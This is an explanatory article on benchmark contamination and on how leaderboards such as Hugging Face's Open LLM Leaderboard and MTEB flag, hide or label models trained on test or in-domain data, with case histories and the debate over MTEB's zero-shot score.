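# How benchmark leaderboards show which models trained on the test data: labelling compared with filtering

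## Contamination, zero-shot evaluation and the choices open to a leaderboard

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers and a rule for scoring a model's attempts. The ranking is easiest to interpret when the problems are equally new to every model, but often they are not. Some developers train on data that the benchmark's creators published for training. Others train on closely related data, and sometimes the test problems themselves end up in a training corpus. The leaderboard's maintainers then have to decide whether such a model stays in the ranking and what to report about its training.

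Readers use these tables mostly to compare models. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) says that MTEB, a leaderboard of models that turn text into lists of numbers, serves both businesses and other users choosing a model and researchers trying to advance the field. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy, who used benchmarks as a signal of relative performance. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, who deeply distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough aid. Seven of the eight chose models mainly on other people's recommendations. Both samples are small, but if comparison is the main use, contamination does harm chiefly when some models have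 seen more of the test data than others, because inflation that raised every score equally would not change the ranking.

### Training, validation and test data

Dataset builders usually divide their examples into three splits. Developers fit a model on the training split, use the validation split to choose settings such as how long to train, and measure the finished model on the test split. MBPP, a set of basic Python programming tasks, has 372 training, 90 validation and 500 test examples. GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems but no validation split. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), which lists these counts, therefore uses 150 randomly sampled problems for validation. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) prints a GSM8K training problem in which Natalia sells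 clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total (72).

The splits normally come from one source, and the blog post *the true test dataset for a generalised task* points out that the test is useless unless they share a distribution. The scheme therefore works much better for testing a system that will handle more data of the same sort than for supporting a claim about general ability.

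### Four kinds of exposure

Contamination, in the broad sense, is any overlap between a model's training data and a benchmark's data that can raise the model's score. The difficulty, as *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) frames it, is that a better result may then reflect either more of the ability the benchmark targets or only memorised test items.

Contamination in the strict sense is test-set leakage, in which the test examples themselves were in the training data. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, were accidentally mixed into GPT-4's training set. OpenAI discovered this while checking for contamination and left BIG-bench out of the reported results.

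GPT-4 is also an example of in-domain training, which means training on a benchmark's official training split, or on data from the same source, but not on its test examples. OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training split in the data for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. It still published the GSM8K score, 92.0%, with an asterisk and a note about the exposure.

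Training and test data from a shared source can raise a score even when no file appears in both. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) considers brain scans, which are stacks of image slices. If one slice of a tumour is in the training data and an adjacent slice is in the test data, a duplicate detector does not flag them because they are different files. Yet they hold nearly the same evidence, so in-domain training in this case is effectively leakage.

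Some developers do not disclose whether their models trained on test data. The GPT-4 report gives no further detail of how OpenAI built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. Readers know about BIG-bench and GSM8K because OpenAI chose to mention them, and they cannot check whether it left anything out. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) proposes a "presumption of contamination" for such cases, which treats test data as compromised if web crawlers can reach it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, instead accept "unknown" as a valid entry on a disclosure form. The presumption is prudent for benchmark designers, but in a ranking it would label nearly every model with closed training data as presumed contaminated, however careful its developer had been.

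Researchers disagree about whether training on a benchmark's training split counts as contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) classes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) on the training split as "not contamination", and fine-tuning on the test split as "cheating". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses the term task contamination for cases where a benchmark's training examples appear in pre-training data, and treats leaked test data as more severe. The disagreement is partly about what a score is meant to measure. The taxonomy's baseline is openly a fine-tuned model, whereas *Measuring AI Reasoning* is concerned with scores that are wrongly taken to come from a model new to the task.

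People tend to report contamination in the strict sense. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024), which draws on volunteers' submissions, lists 432 contamination events. Of these, 317 concerned test splits, 95 validation splits and only 20 training splits. The number for training splits is probably low more because contributors did not think them worth reporting than because developers seldom use them.

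### Why a legitimate score can still mislead

Dataset builders publish a training split so that people will train on it. "Anything goes on the training set," writes Moritz Hardt in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*; the competition happens on the test set. When all contestants start from the same training data, the test score compares their methods of learning from it, which is worth measuring. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) extends the point to language models, arguing that adding task-relevant data to pre-training is not malpractice, unlike training on the test data.

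The score can mislead a reader who uses it to predict performance on other data. In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) tested ten search systems on MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries and passages, and on 18 other retrieval datasets. Most of the systems had trained on MS MARCO. The baseline, BM25, is a keyword-matching formula with no neural training. The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move towards the top of the first ten results.

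| System | Score on MS MARCO | Average on the other datasets, relative to BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (no training on MS MARCO) | 0.228 | – |
| DeepCT | 0.296 | −27.9% |
| docT5query | 0.338 | +1.6% |
| SPARTA | 0.351 | −20.3% |
| ANCE | 0.388 | −7.4% |
| ColBERT | 0.401 | +2.5% |
| TAS-B | 0.408 | −2.8% |
| BM25+CE | 0.413 | +11% |

All seven trained systems beat BM25 on MS MARCO, the dataset they had trained for, but four of them fell behind it on other datasets. SPARTA scored higher than docT5query on MS MARCO and much lower on the rest. The best system on MS MARCO was also the best on new data, so the MS MARCO score has some value, but the scores of the mid-ranked systems would have been little help to anyone choosing a search system for a different collection of documents.

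In-domain training also distorts comparisons, because developers do different amounts of it. Hardt's essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems likens this to choosing between a worse student who prepared well for the exam and a better one who prepared less. *Measuring AI Reasoning* gives a rough numerical example. A model whose training data included three GSM8K-style problems may have to reason through a fourth, but after 10,000 it may be able to solve the next by completing a familiar pattern.

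Wang and Heckel (2026) show how large the effect can be in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with variants that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. On the published scores the variants led by 27.07% on average, but the gap almost disappeared once every model had received the same preparation. This was reinforcement learning (training by reward) on one labelled example and then on the benchmark's questions, with the majority vote among the model's own answers replacing the answer key. Although the second stage trains on the test questions, it does not use the correct answers, and in a check on the MATH500 benchmark the models did almost equally well on a half of the questions left out of the preparation. One family of variants, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead, so familiarity does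 not explain every gain from fine-tuning.

Zero-shot evaluation is the usual way to try to avoid both problems. A zero-shot score comes from a dataset that the developer did not use any part of in training. In computer vision, the term used to mean recognising categories of object that were not in the training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper on the image model CLIP, widened it to cover unseen datasets. Leaderboards use the wider sense but apply different rules, so the term means little unless the reader knows which rule was used. Chung and colleagues consider leaked test examples less of a problem at MTEB than training on splits from the same sources as the benchmark's tasks. They publish the share of the benchmark's datasets that each model did not train on.

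### What maintainers can do

A maintainer who knows or suspects that a model's training data overlaps with the benchmark has roughly five options:

- remove the model from the table for good;
- hide it in the default view, with a setting that brings it back;
- label it, keeping it in the table with its training exposure beside its score;
- replace the affected scores, discarding the model's result on a contaminated task and entering another model's result in its place;
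- change the test, by writing new questions or keeping the questions private.

Removing and hiding are both forms of filtering because they leave models out based on their training data. Score replacement keeps the model in the ranking and takes away only the advantage it gained from the contaminated task.

A leaderboard can keep its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but Angulo and colleagues argue that this closes only one of five routes to an inflated score. The questions may still derive from public documents, as when someone builds a private genomics benchmark from published case reports. A model's training data may extend past the event that a question asks it to predict. New questions may follow an old template so closely that the model can skip the intended reasoning. A model with access to tools may also find the answers during the test. The argument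 rests mostly on definitions and does not establish how much each route adds to a score. A leaderboard with private questions can therefore still have reason to describe what its models trained on.

Another option, proposed by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it, so that all of them are equally prepared. The result depends on the data chosen. Wang and Heckel found that one model's accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16% across fine-tuning sets. The evaluator must also be able to train each model, which rules out many commercial ones. For now, the method seems better suited to research than to a public leaderboard.

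Filtering and labelling differ in what they make public, what they reward developers for doing, and what a reader can infer from a score. Filtering gives a cleaner comparison among the models that remain, but it removes results from the leaderboard. Where it relies on developers' own statements, a developer who discloses training on the benchmark's data can lose a place that another keeps by saying nothing. Labelling keeps the results visible but leaves readers to guess how many points that training added.

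### Early forerunners

Contest organisers sorted entries by training data before language-model leaderboards existed. The ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition competition that began in 2010, supplied training images and released test images without their labels, and teams sent their predictions to a server for scoring. Hiding the labels prevented the simplest kind of leakage, but it didn't stop teams from training on extra images from elsewhere.

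*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) shows two ways of handling teams that used outside data. In the 2013 results, parentheses mark the scores of these teams, which were not part of the official competition. In 2014 the organisers allowed outside data but gave it a separate track in each of three tasks, with separate columns in the results. In classification, the best entry with provided data had the lower error, at 6.7% compared with 11.4% for the best entry with outside data. In object detection, the best entry with outside data had the higher average precision, at 43.9% compared with 37.2%. The tracks had different entrants, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the extra images, but readers could see which results followed the same data rules.

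ImageNet treated training on the official split as the norm and labelled entries that used outside data, because the contest compared methods of learning from equal data. BEIR tested how search systems cope with unfamiliar data, so Thakur and colleagues put a double dagger on each in-domain score, where the system had trained on the dataset being tested. The dagger applies to individual scores rather than whole models. DPR, which had trained on Natural Questions, has one on its score for that dataset (0.474, against 0.329 for BM25) but not on its MS MARCO score. Since most of the systems had trained on MS MARCO, Thakur and colleagues printed those results but left them out of the zero-shot comparison. BEIR thus combined labelling with a kind of filtering that removed a dataset from the comparison but kept every model.

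Research papers still use this convention. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) prints a score in grey wherever the model's training data included that dataset's training set. Researchers can easily add these marks when they fine-tune the models themselves or, as with BEIR, pick a handful of public systems whose training data they know. A leaderboard open to submissions has to get this information from the developers whose models it ranks.

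## The Open LLM Leaderboard: flagging and hiding contaminated models

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, started its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. Anyone could submit a language model with downloadable weights, and Hugging Face ran the same tests on each one using its own computers. Its evaluation team tested over 11,000 models before archiving the project, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. The team had each model's weights but usually not its training data, so it relied on users to notice suspicious scores.

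### How a model got its flag

The flagging system began with trurl-2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model. TNTOutburst, in *[FLAG] Voicelab/trurl-2-13b*, pointed out that it far outscored the best 70-billion-parameter models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It scored 78.59, while the next-best model of its size scored 59.39. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest ending for a passage, it came only 144th among models of its size. Its developer, Voicelab, had openly listed MMLU data among the training sources. One user asked for a column of contamination warnings and another wanted contaminated models removed, but the maintainers introduced a flag instead.

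The procedure that developed from this case was mostly manual:

1. A user opens a public discussion with "[FLAG]" and the model's name in the title, and gives the evidence.
2. The maintainers examine the report. They act quickly on clear cases, and in ambiguous ones they usually give the developer a week to answer.
3. If they accept the report, they add the model by hand to a list in the leaderboard's code, with a link to the discussion.
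4. The software reads this list when it builds the table and adds "Flagged" to the model's name. The link takes readers to the discussion.
5. From December 2023, the software also leaves flagged models out of the default view, and readers can change a setting to bring them back.

The third step could be a one-line edit, such as the one in Habib's *flag model* that added a merged Mistral model. *Identifying flagged datasets*, by jerome-white, quotes the leaderboard's help text, which said that a flagged model "should probably be ignored!"

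A flag did not always mean contamination. Hugging Face's *FAQ* says that flags also covered models copied from other people without proper credit, and that developers could contest a flag in a new discussion. Hugging Face's *Commit History* records that the maintainers also flagged some models whose developers had not correctly declared them as merges. Readers had to follow the link to learn why a model was flagged.

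The maintainers refused to automate the flags. CoreyMorris, in *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, wanted a list of confirmed cases for people who analysed the leaderboard's results. The maintainers pointed to their hand-kept list and said automation would let people flag models for the wrong reasons, such as to harm a competitor. The worry was reasonable, because many of the users who filed reports had their own models on the leaderboard. But without automation, every flag had to wait for a maintainer.

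A second list contained models that the software permanently removed from the table. It included trurl-2-13b, and Clémentine Fourrier later added three models whose developers had asked to leave the leaderboard, in *added tigerbot models to do not submit per authors request*. The leaderboard therefore used labelling, a default filter (which MTEB has also used) and permanent removal at the same time.

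### Merged models at the top of the table

The default filter came out of a dispute in the winter of 2023–24 over merged models, which are made by combining the weights of existing models. One popular technique, SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), picks a point between two models' weights along an arc. Merging needs little computing power, and merged models can be merged again. By December 2023, merged models with 7 billion parameters were outscoring models ten times their size.

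A thread titled *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* traced many of the high scores to two fine-tuning datasets. Both contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A user called HDiffusion searched the top 20 and listed ten models with apparent links to these datasets. One line of descent ran through four models:

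- LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, which its developer had fine-tuned on Nectar;
- trinity-v1, a merge containing LeoScorpius;
- go-bruins-v2.1.1, based on trinity-v1;
- GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B, which contained go-bruins.

HDiffusion cleared two of the ten models. One was SOLAR, whose developer had used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, and the other was a fine-tune of SOLAR. The maintainers tested models from the list, reported contamination on at least TruthfulQA, and announced that they would flag these models. They also began hiding flagged models by default to keep the table readable.

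The ranking was an average of six benchmarks, some of which fine-tuning could raise much further than others. In xxyyy123's thread *Brainstorming*, one comment compared the base model Mistral-7B with the best score that any of its fine-tunes had reached on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Largest gain over base Mistral-7B, in points |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 30.6 |
| ARC (science questions) | 13.1 |
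| HellaSwag | 5.1 |
| WinoGrande (what a word such as "it" refers to) | 4.2 |
| MMLU | 1.1 |

A model with the largest gains on both GSM8K and TruthfulQA would have raised its average score by 11 points from those two benchmarks alone. Some of the GSM8K gain may reflect better arithmetic, but these were also the two benchmarks whose questions, or rewordings of them, repeatedly appeared in fine-tuning data.

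### How contamination passed to descendants

A merged model's weights blend those of its parents, so it can retain some of what a parent learned from test questions. People also chose parents by leaderboard score. *Expand the existing or introduce a new "knowledge base" of the leaderboard* describes developers who took the top models without reading the discussions, merged them and got a higher score. A contaminated model was therefore more likely to become a parent than a clean model of equal ability.

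In *Discussion thread*, which Fourrier opened to collect detection methods, the user Phil337 argued that false gains add up when models are merged, so two parents with 1.5 unearned points each on TruthfulQA might produce a model with nearly 3. Phil337 estimated from informal tests that repeated merging and fine-tuning inflated scores by 5 to 8 points. There is no obvious reason why blending weights would add the gains together rather than average them, except perhaps where the parents had memorised different questions. A controlled test would compare merges of the same models trained with and without the contaminated data, but nobody in the dispute offered one.

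The maintainers flagged individual models, and a flag did not carry over to a model's descendants. *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* (rishiraj, 2024) describes the most damaging case, Marcoroni-7B-v3. Users suspected it of GSM8K contamination, partly because of its ancestry, and asked the maintainers to flag it, but its developer deleted it first. In January 2024, many of its descendants were still on the leaderboard. Another user traced the ancestry of Labonne's Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B back to it. Labonne asked the maintainers to flag all the affected models, "including mine of course", and began rebuilding from other parent models.

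Nobody proved that Marcoroni was contaminated, and HDiffusion warned against treating the suspicion as fact. The maintainers usually didn't flag deleted models because these no longer appeared in the table. This made sense for the table, but anyone checking a model derived from a deleted one had no ruling on whether the original was contaminated.

The same problem arose even when a developer openly declared the contamination. The developer of Garrulus explained in *so whats the hypothesis?* that they had made it by training the then-leading model on 1,200 slightly modified Winograd schemata, the kind of puzzle that WinoGrande contains. HDiffusion, in *[ flag ] udkai/Garrulus*, asked for a flag so that nobody would merge it by mistake. The maintainers agreed, but MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, then listed a series of merges built on Garrulus or on Turdus, a less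 contaminated version. Every 7B model with a higher average than NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated, and NeuralBeagle14 was itself a suspected descendant of Marcoroni. The maintainers flagged all the models on MichaelKarpe's list.

### What the maintainers accepted as evidence

The simplest evidence of contamination was a developer's own statement, followed by signs that the model was built from a contaminated dataset or another contaminated model. For other cases, the maintainers used a detection tool that compares how a suspect model and a reference model predict the benchmark's text. The tool prints the share of test items with a result below 0.1. According to its instructions, a share above 0.85 is a strong sign that the developer trained the model on the dataset.

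The tool was central to *[FLAG] fblgit/una-xaberius-34b-v1beta*, an angry thread from December 2023. The model's developer, fblgit, credited its scores to a method called UNA but refused to publish the code. The model scored 63.38 on GSM8K, compared with 50.64 for its base model, Yi-34B. The maintainers ran the tool, got 0.99 and reported a "99% chance" of contamination, although the tool's output is a share of test items, not a probability. fblgit then ran the tool on the model's two ancestors, which scored about 0.94 according to the maintainers' summary. If the tool was right, most of the contamination had probably come from the base model.

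Some users wanted the maintainers to flag either every model based on Yi-34B or none of them. Others replied that developers were responsible for checking what they built on. The maintainers kept the flag, said they were checking the base models and locked the thread. If a flag is only a warning about a score, it does not matter who introduced the contamination, but then the other Yi-34B models should have carried the same warning.

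Users also struggled to reproduce the tool's results. The maintainers had reported 0.96 on TruthfulQA for trinity-v1. One user spent a day trying and never got above 0.75, and another, using Mistral-7B as the reference model, got 0.35. The second user got 0.95 on GSM8K, but almost every Mistral fine-tune scored high there. With Llama-7B as the reference, even Mistral-7B scored 0.91. Trinity-v1's descent from a model trained on Nectar is therefore stronger evidence against it than the test results.

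A later model was flagged by mistake. fblgit (2024), in *FLAG*, accused luxia-21.4b-alignment-v1.2 of GSM8K contamination because the tool gave 0.29 when comparing it with an earlier version. That was far below the tool's threshold of 0.85, but the maintainers flagged the model anyway when its developers had not answered after a week. The developers later replied that the earlier version was the wrong reference and that the right one gave 0.34, also far below the threshold. They said the new version scored higher because they had trained it to use fewer colons, since the leaderboard's version of GSM8K cut off answers at the first colon. Fourrier removed the flag.

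The maintainers' definition of contamination also shifted. In December 2023 they assumed that every model trained on MetaMath, a dataset of reworded GSM8K problems, was at least partly contaminated. Weeks later they were still discussing whether rewording counted as contamination, and leaned towards saying it did not. But in *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)* they did count a test question that had been changed only by spelling out its numeral. By June 2024, Fourrier was defending luxia partly by arguing that MetaMath draws on GSM8K's training split. This defence relied on the difference between test-set leakage and in-domain training, which the single label "Flagged" could not show.

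### Speed, coverage and what readers could see

Some reports led to a flag within days, and others never did. One user complained that the maintainers had not acted on a report about Turdus after two days, and that new users could post only once every 24 hours. Fourrier explained that each check took time from other work on the leaderboard. She thought the underlying problem was poor metadata, because the team had no good way to make developers declare their fine-tuning data or parent models. In July 2024, Hugging Face's open discussions still included a request for a setting to show only models with a linked dataset.

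The maintainers could not easily test every model either. The tool needed the probabilities that a model assigned to each piece of text, which the leaderboard had not saved during evaluation. A mid-2024 copy of the hand-kept list on Hugging Face is 17.4 kB, enough for about 150 flagged models at most, and by then the team had evaluated over 7,400. Most unflagged models had never been reported or checked.

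Case-by-case filtering removed many of the most conspicuous merges from the default ranking, and the public discussions let readers judge the evidence. It worked less well as a warning to people building new models. distantquant filed *Flagging "udkai/Garrulus" for intentional Winogrande contamination* without knowing that the model had already been reported twice. jerome-white found that the names of the result files Hugging Face published for researchers didn't show which models had been flagged, so anyone analysing the files had to consult the list in the code.

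Readers also could not see how much contamination had inflated a flagged score. Phil337 guessed that go-bruins-v2.1.1 should have scored about 66 instead of 75, which would still have been very good for its size. Other users found it the best small model they had tried for storytelling or humour. The maintainers agreed that a contaminated model is not necessarily bad, but the default view still hid flagged models.

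### The 2024 rebuild and the closure

In June 2024 the maintainers replaced all the benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons. Models had reached human baselines on several of the old tests, some newer models showed signs of contamination (especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA), and some tests contained errors, including the GSM8K colon problem. The six replacements were:

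- MMLU-Pro, a harder and cleaner version of MMLU;
- GPQA, science questions written by experts;
- MuSR, long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries;
- the hardest problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems;
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions;
- BIG-Bench Hard, 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench.

One criterion for choosing the new tests was that current models should be generally free of contamination on them. GPQA's creators also restricted access to its questions. The leaderboard team added a "maintainer's choice" list of trusted developers that readers could filter by, and let users vote on which models to evaluate first.

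The rebuild removed the advantage models had gained by training on the old test questions, whether or not anyone had reported those models. Some models with high GSM8K scores fell almost to zero on the MATH problems. Contamination may explain part of that drop, but the new problems were much harder, and Hugging Face also noticed that some fine-tuning for chat had damaged models' mathematical ability.

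Disputes continued after the new benchmarks were introduced, because developers could still train on public test questions or close variants of them. In *FLAG*, fblgit raised the first flag after the rebuild, against Homer-v0.5. When given part of a MATH test problem, the model predicted the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly 38.8% of the time, only slightly more often than a related model from Qwen, at 37.5%. Homer's developer found stronger evidence by searching OpenMathInstruct-2, a dataset used in training, which contained questions that differed from test questions by a single number. Such questions could also be variants of similar problems in the training split, so they do not prove test-set leakage. The developer accepted the flag and apologised.

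fblgit, in *[FLAG] contamination MATH `bond005/meno-tiny-0.1`*, later reported a larger gap (35.2% compared with 27.1%) for a model whose developer denied using that dataset. The model's accuracy had risen by about as much on reworded versions of the test, which suggests broader familiarity with such problems at least as much as memorisation of the test's wording.

In January 2024 the maintainers hoped to have an acceptable solution to contamination by the end of March. In the Homer discussion, after the rebuild, they were still looking for a reliable detection method and hoped to have one for a third version. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) tested several techniques on mathematical problems and found that none reliably separated contaminated items from clean ones. Mathis suspected that contamination from pre-training is harder to detect than contamination from fine-tuning,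 which was behind most of the leaderboard's disputes.

The third version never appeared. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard had been retired, and recommended several specialised leaderboards run by other groups. In the post, burtenshaw argued that sharing the work would be more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model, but did not mention contamination. One user replied that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their own models with others.

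## MTEB: from a filter to a label

The Open LLM Leaderboard depended on users' reports. The maintainers of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) instead ask developers to declare their training data. In January 2025 they began using these declarations to hide models by default. Community members objected that this punished honest developers, and within months the maintainers replaced the filter with a label that shows each model's exposure as a percentage.

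### Text embeddings and how MTEB tests them

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A search engine can compute its documents' embeddings in advance, then compute each query's embedding and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to it. This is called semantic search, one of the uses of embeddings that *MMTEB* (2025) mentions. Unlike keyword matching, it can find a document that shares no words with the query.

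Muennighoff and colleagues launched MTEB in 2022 as a broader alternative to existing retrieval benchmarks. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* (2025), it also covered classification, clustering and reranking (putting a list of search results into a better order). One classification dataset, Banking77, contains questions from bank customers. The evaluator computes an embedding for each question, then fits a simple classifier that uses the embeddings to sort the questions by topic. Fitting the classifier does not change the embedding model. The model can still be zero-shot on Banking77, because the term refers only to what the embedding model trained on beforehand.

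MTEB has since become a collection of benchmarks, each with its own list of datasets. Some cover a single language or a field such as chemistry. The leaderboard opens on a multilingual benchmark, but readers can choose another, and a model's exposure depends on which one they choose.

At first, developers ran the tests themselves and, following the instructions in Hugging Face's *MTEB*, pasted the scores into their model's description page, from which the leaderboard collected them. Developers now submit results in a pull request, a proposed change to a shared repository that other people can review before a maintainer merges it. Chung and colleagues explain that each model also needs a reference implementation, so that anyone can rerun the tests. This makes a false score fairly easy to expose, but a false statement about training data is much harder to catch, because rerunning the model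 gives the same score whether or not the statement is true.

### Declaring training data

Every model on the leaderboard has a metadata record with details such as its size, licence and languages. The record once had a field for the benchmarks on which the model was zero-shot, and MTEB's maintainers assumed that a model was not zero-shot unless this field said so. They later replaced it with a field called `training_datasets`, where developers list the datasets they trained the model on. If a developer leaves this field blank, MTEB treats the model's training data as undisclosed.

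The first version of the field recorded splits as well as datasets. The instructions included an example in which a model's record lists ArguAna, one of MTEB's datasets, and gives "test" as the split the model trained on. Such an entry gives readers much more information than the Open LLM Leaderboard's "Flagged" because it identifies both the dataset and the split. Under the instructions, anyone who found contamination in a model's training data was welcome to open an issue or, preferably, submit the correction themselves.

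According to MTEB's current documentation, *Models*, the field now holds only a set of dataset names. The documentation's example is still a model trained on the ArguAna test set, but its entry would now read only "ArguAna". A model trained on the official training split would have the same entry, so the record no longer distinguishes test-set leakage from in-domain training.

Other fields let readers check some declarations. A developer can link to the training data, if it is public, and name the base model that theirs is adapted from. The base model field would have been useful in the disputes over merged language models, although it can name only one model.

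### The zero-shot score

MTEB turns the declared list into a single number, the zero-shot score z:

z = 1 − n_train / n_total

Here n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark, and n_train is the number of those that the model trained on. If a model trained on 2 of a benchmark's 40 datasets, z = 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, or 95%. A z of 100% means that the developer has declared no training on any of the benchmark's datasets.

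The published example is e5-mistral-7b-instruct, an embedding model by Wang and colleagues, which has a z of 95% on the second version of the English benchmark. Chung and colleagues call the remaining 5% a "leak", although they are describing training on the official training splits, which they distinguish from leaked test examples. The model does well across the benchmark, and they take this as a sign that it generalises to unfamiliar tasks. This is reasonable, since training on two or so datasets out of dozens could not account for good results on all the others.

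Suppose training on a dataset raises a model's score on it by g points and leaves its other scores unchanged. The model's mean score over the benchmark then rises by (1 − z) × g, where z is the share of the benchmark's datasets that the model did not train on. If g is 10 points, a model with a z of 95% gains half a point and a model with a z of 50% gains 5 points. MTEB publishes z but not g, which differs between models and datasets. Training on one dataset may also help with similar ones, in which case the formula underestimates the effect.

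The effect on a model's rank is harder to predict, because the leaderboard uses a Borda count unless the reader chooses to rank by the mean. On each dataset, a model receives a point for every model it beats, and its total over all the datasets decides its rank. If there are 100 models, one that moves from 30th to first on two datasets gains 58 points, whether its accuracy rose by half a point or by ten. A little in-domain training can therefore add many Borda points on a dataset where many models have nearly equal scores.

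### What the score leaves out

The formula counts each dataset once, whatever its size. A developer who trained on a few hundred examples from a dataset gets the same z as one who trained on a million, or repeated them many times.

A single z for the whole benchmark also hides which tasks the exposure affects. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 40 datasets test retrieval, and a model trained on two of those 10 and none of the other 30. Its z is 95% for the whole benchmark but only 80% for retrieval, and someone choosing a search model needs the retrieval figure.

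Values of z from different benchmarks are not comparable either. A model trained on four of a benchmark's datasets has a z of 90% if the benchmark has 40 datasets and 96% if it has 100. The maintainers can also raise models' z by dropping the datasets that developers most often train on. This is sensible if the aim is to test models on unfamiliar data, and *MMTEB* introduced an English benchmark for zero-shot evaluation. But an increase in z between two versions of a benchmark may then reflect the new list of datasets more than any change in how developers train.

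Training on similar data from other sources does not affect z. When MTEB's maintainers reviewed the new field, Roman Solomatin gave two examples. The first was NLLB, a large collection of translated text. A model trained on it may already have seen some of the sentences in MTEB's bitext mining tasks, where the model has to match sentences with their translations, but it is hard to tell which tasks are affected. The second was Wikipedia, which could overlap with many of the benchmark's datasets. Solomatin thought that finding these overlaps would take extensive testing. Until someone does that testing, a model trained on most of Wikipedia can have a z of 100% on a benchmark made largely of Wikipedia passages. Chung and colleagues describe z both as a measure of distributional overlap and as a coarse estimate. The second description is more accurate, because the formula compares only the names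 of datasets, not their text.

A developer can also fit a model to the benchmark without training on any of its data. For example, they could train ten versions, test each on MTEB and release the one with the best score. The released model's zero-shot percentage (z) could be 100%, even though its benchmark score would partly reflect luck and selection. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025), which announced a later benchmark from the same maintainers, warns that repeated evaluation on the same public datasets opens a gap between reported scores and performance on new data. It calls zero-shot performance on public benchmarks at best an approximation of generalisation.

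Finally, z is only as accurate as the declarations. One reviewer of the new field pointed out that it would accept any name, including "ABCDE", which is not a dataset in MTEB. The contributor who added the field agreed that a check would be good, but expected people to list datasets from outside MTEB too, which a check against MTEB's own list would reject. A misspelt name would presumably match no dataset and make z too high. Forgotten or concealed datasets have the same effect. Since nearly all of these errors raise z, it is best treated as an upper limit.

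The formula cannot be applied to a model whose training data is undisclosed, because n_train is unknown. Counting n_train as zero would give a z of 100% and reward developers for not disclosing their data. Assuming that the model trained on everything would give a z of 0%, which would be unfair to careful developers with closed data. The maintainers needed a separate rule for these models, and they argued about what it should be.

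### The debate in pull request 1710

The argument took place in MTEB's pull request 1710 over two or three days in January 2025. *Zero shot* (x-tabdeveloping, 2025) added a filter for zero-shot models to the leaderboard, with an error message that would appear if the filter removed every model. The first plan, agreed with the maintainer Kenneth Enevoldsen, was to keep models with undisclosed training data in the table and mark them with a warning sign.

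Orion Weller, a co-author of *MMTEB*, strongly recommended removing them. Weller thought that showing them at all defeated the purpose of the filter and "continues to incentivize keeping data hidden". Enevoldsen replied with three possible views of the leaderboard and three example models: an imaginary OpenModel with fully open data, an OpenAI model with undisclosed data, and an imaginary FineTuneOnTrain, whose developer had inflated its score by training it on the training set.

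| Example model | Strict view | Soft view | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenModel | shown | shown | shown |
| OpenAI's model | hidden | shown with a warning sign | shown with a symbol |
| FineTuneOnTrain | hidden | hidden | shown with a symbol |

Enevoldsen worried that a strict default would leave most benchmarks too empty. Readers who could not find the models they wanted would switch to the view with all models, which included the inflated scores, or go to another leaderboard, over which the maintainers had no influence. Enevoldsen therefore wanted the leaderboard to appeal to commercial developers as well.

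Enevoldsen would happily recommend OpenAI's or Cohere's models to a friend without knowing what they had trained on, but probably not FineTuneOnTrain. This means trusting a developer's reputation when the training data is undisclosed. That may well be right for large companies, whose customers would notice a model that worked only on benchmarks. But the soft view meant trusting every model with undisclosed training data in the same way, including those from developers with no reputation to lose.

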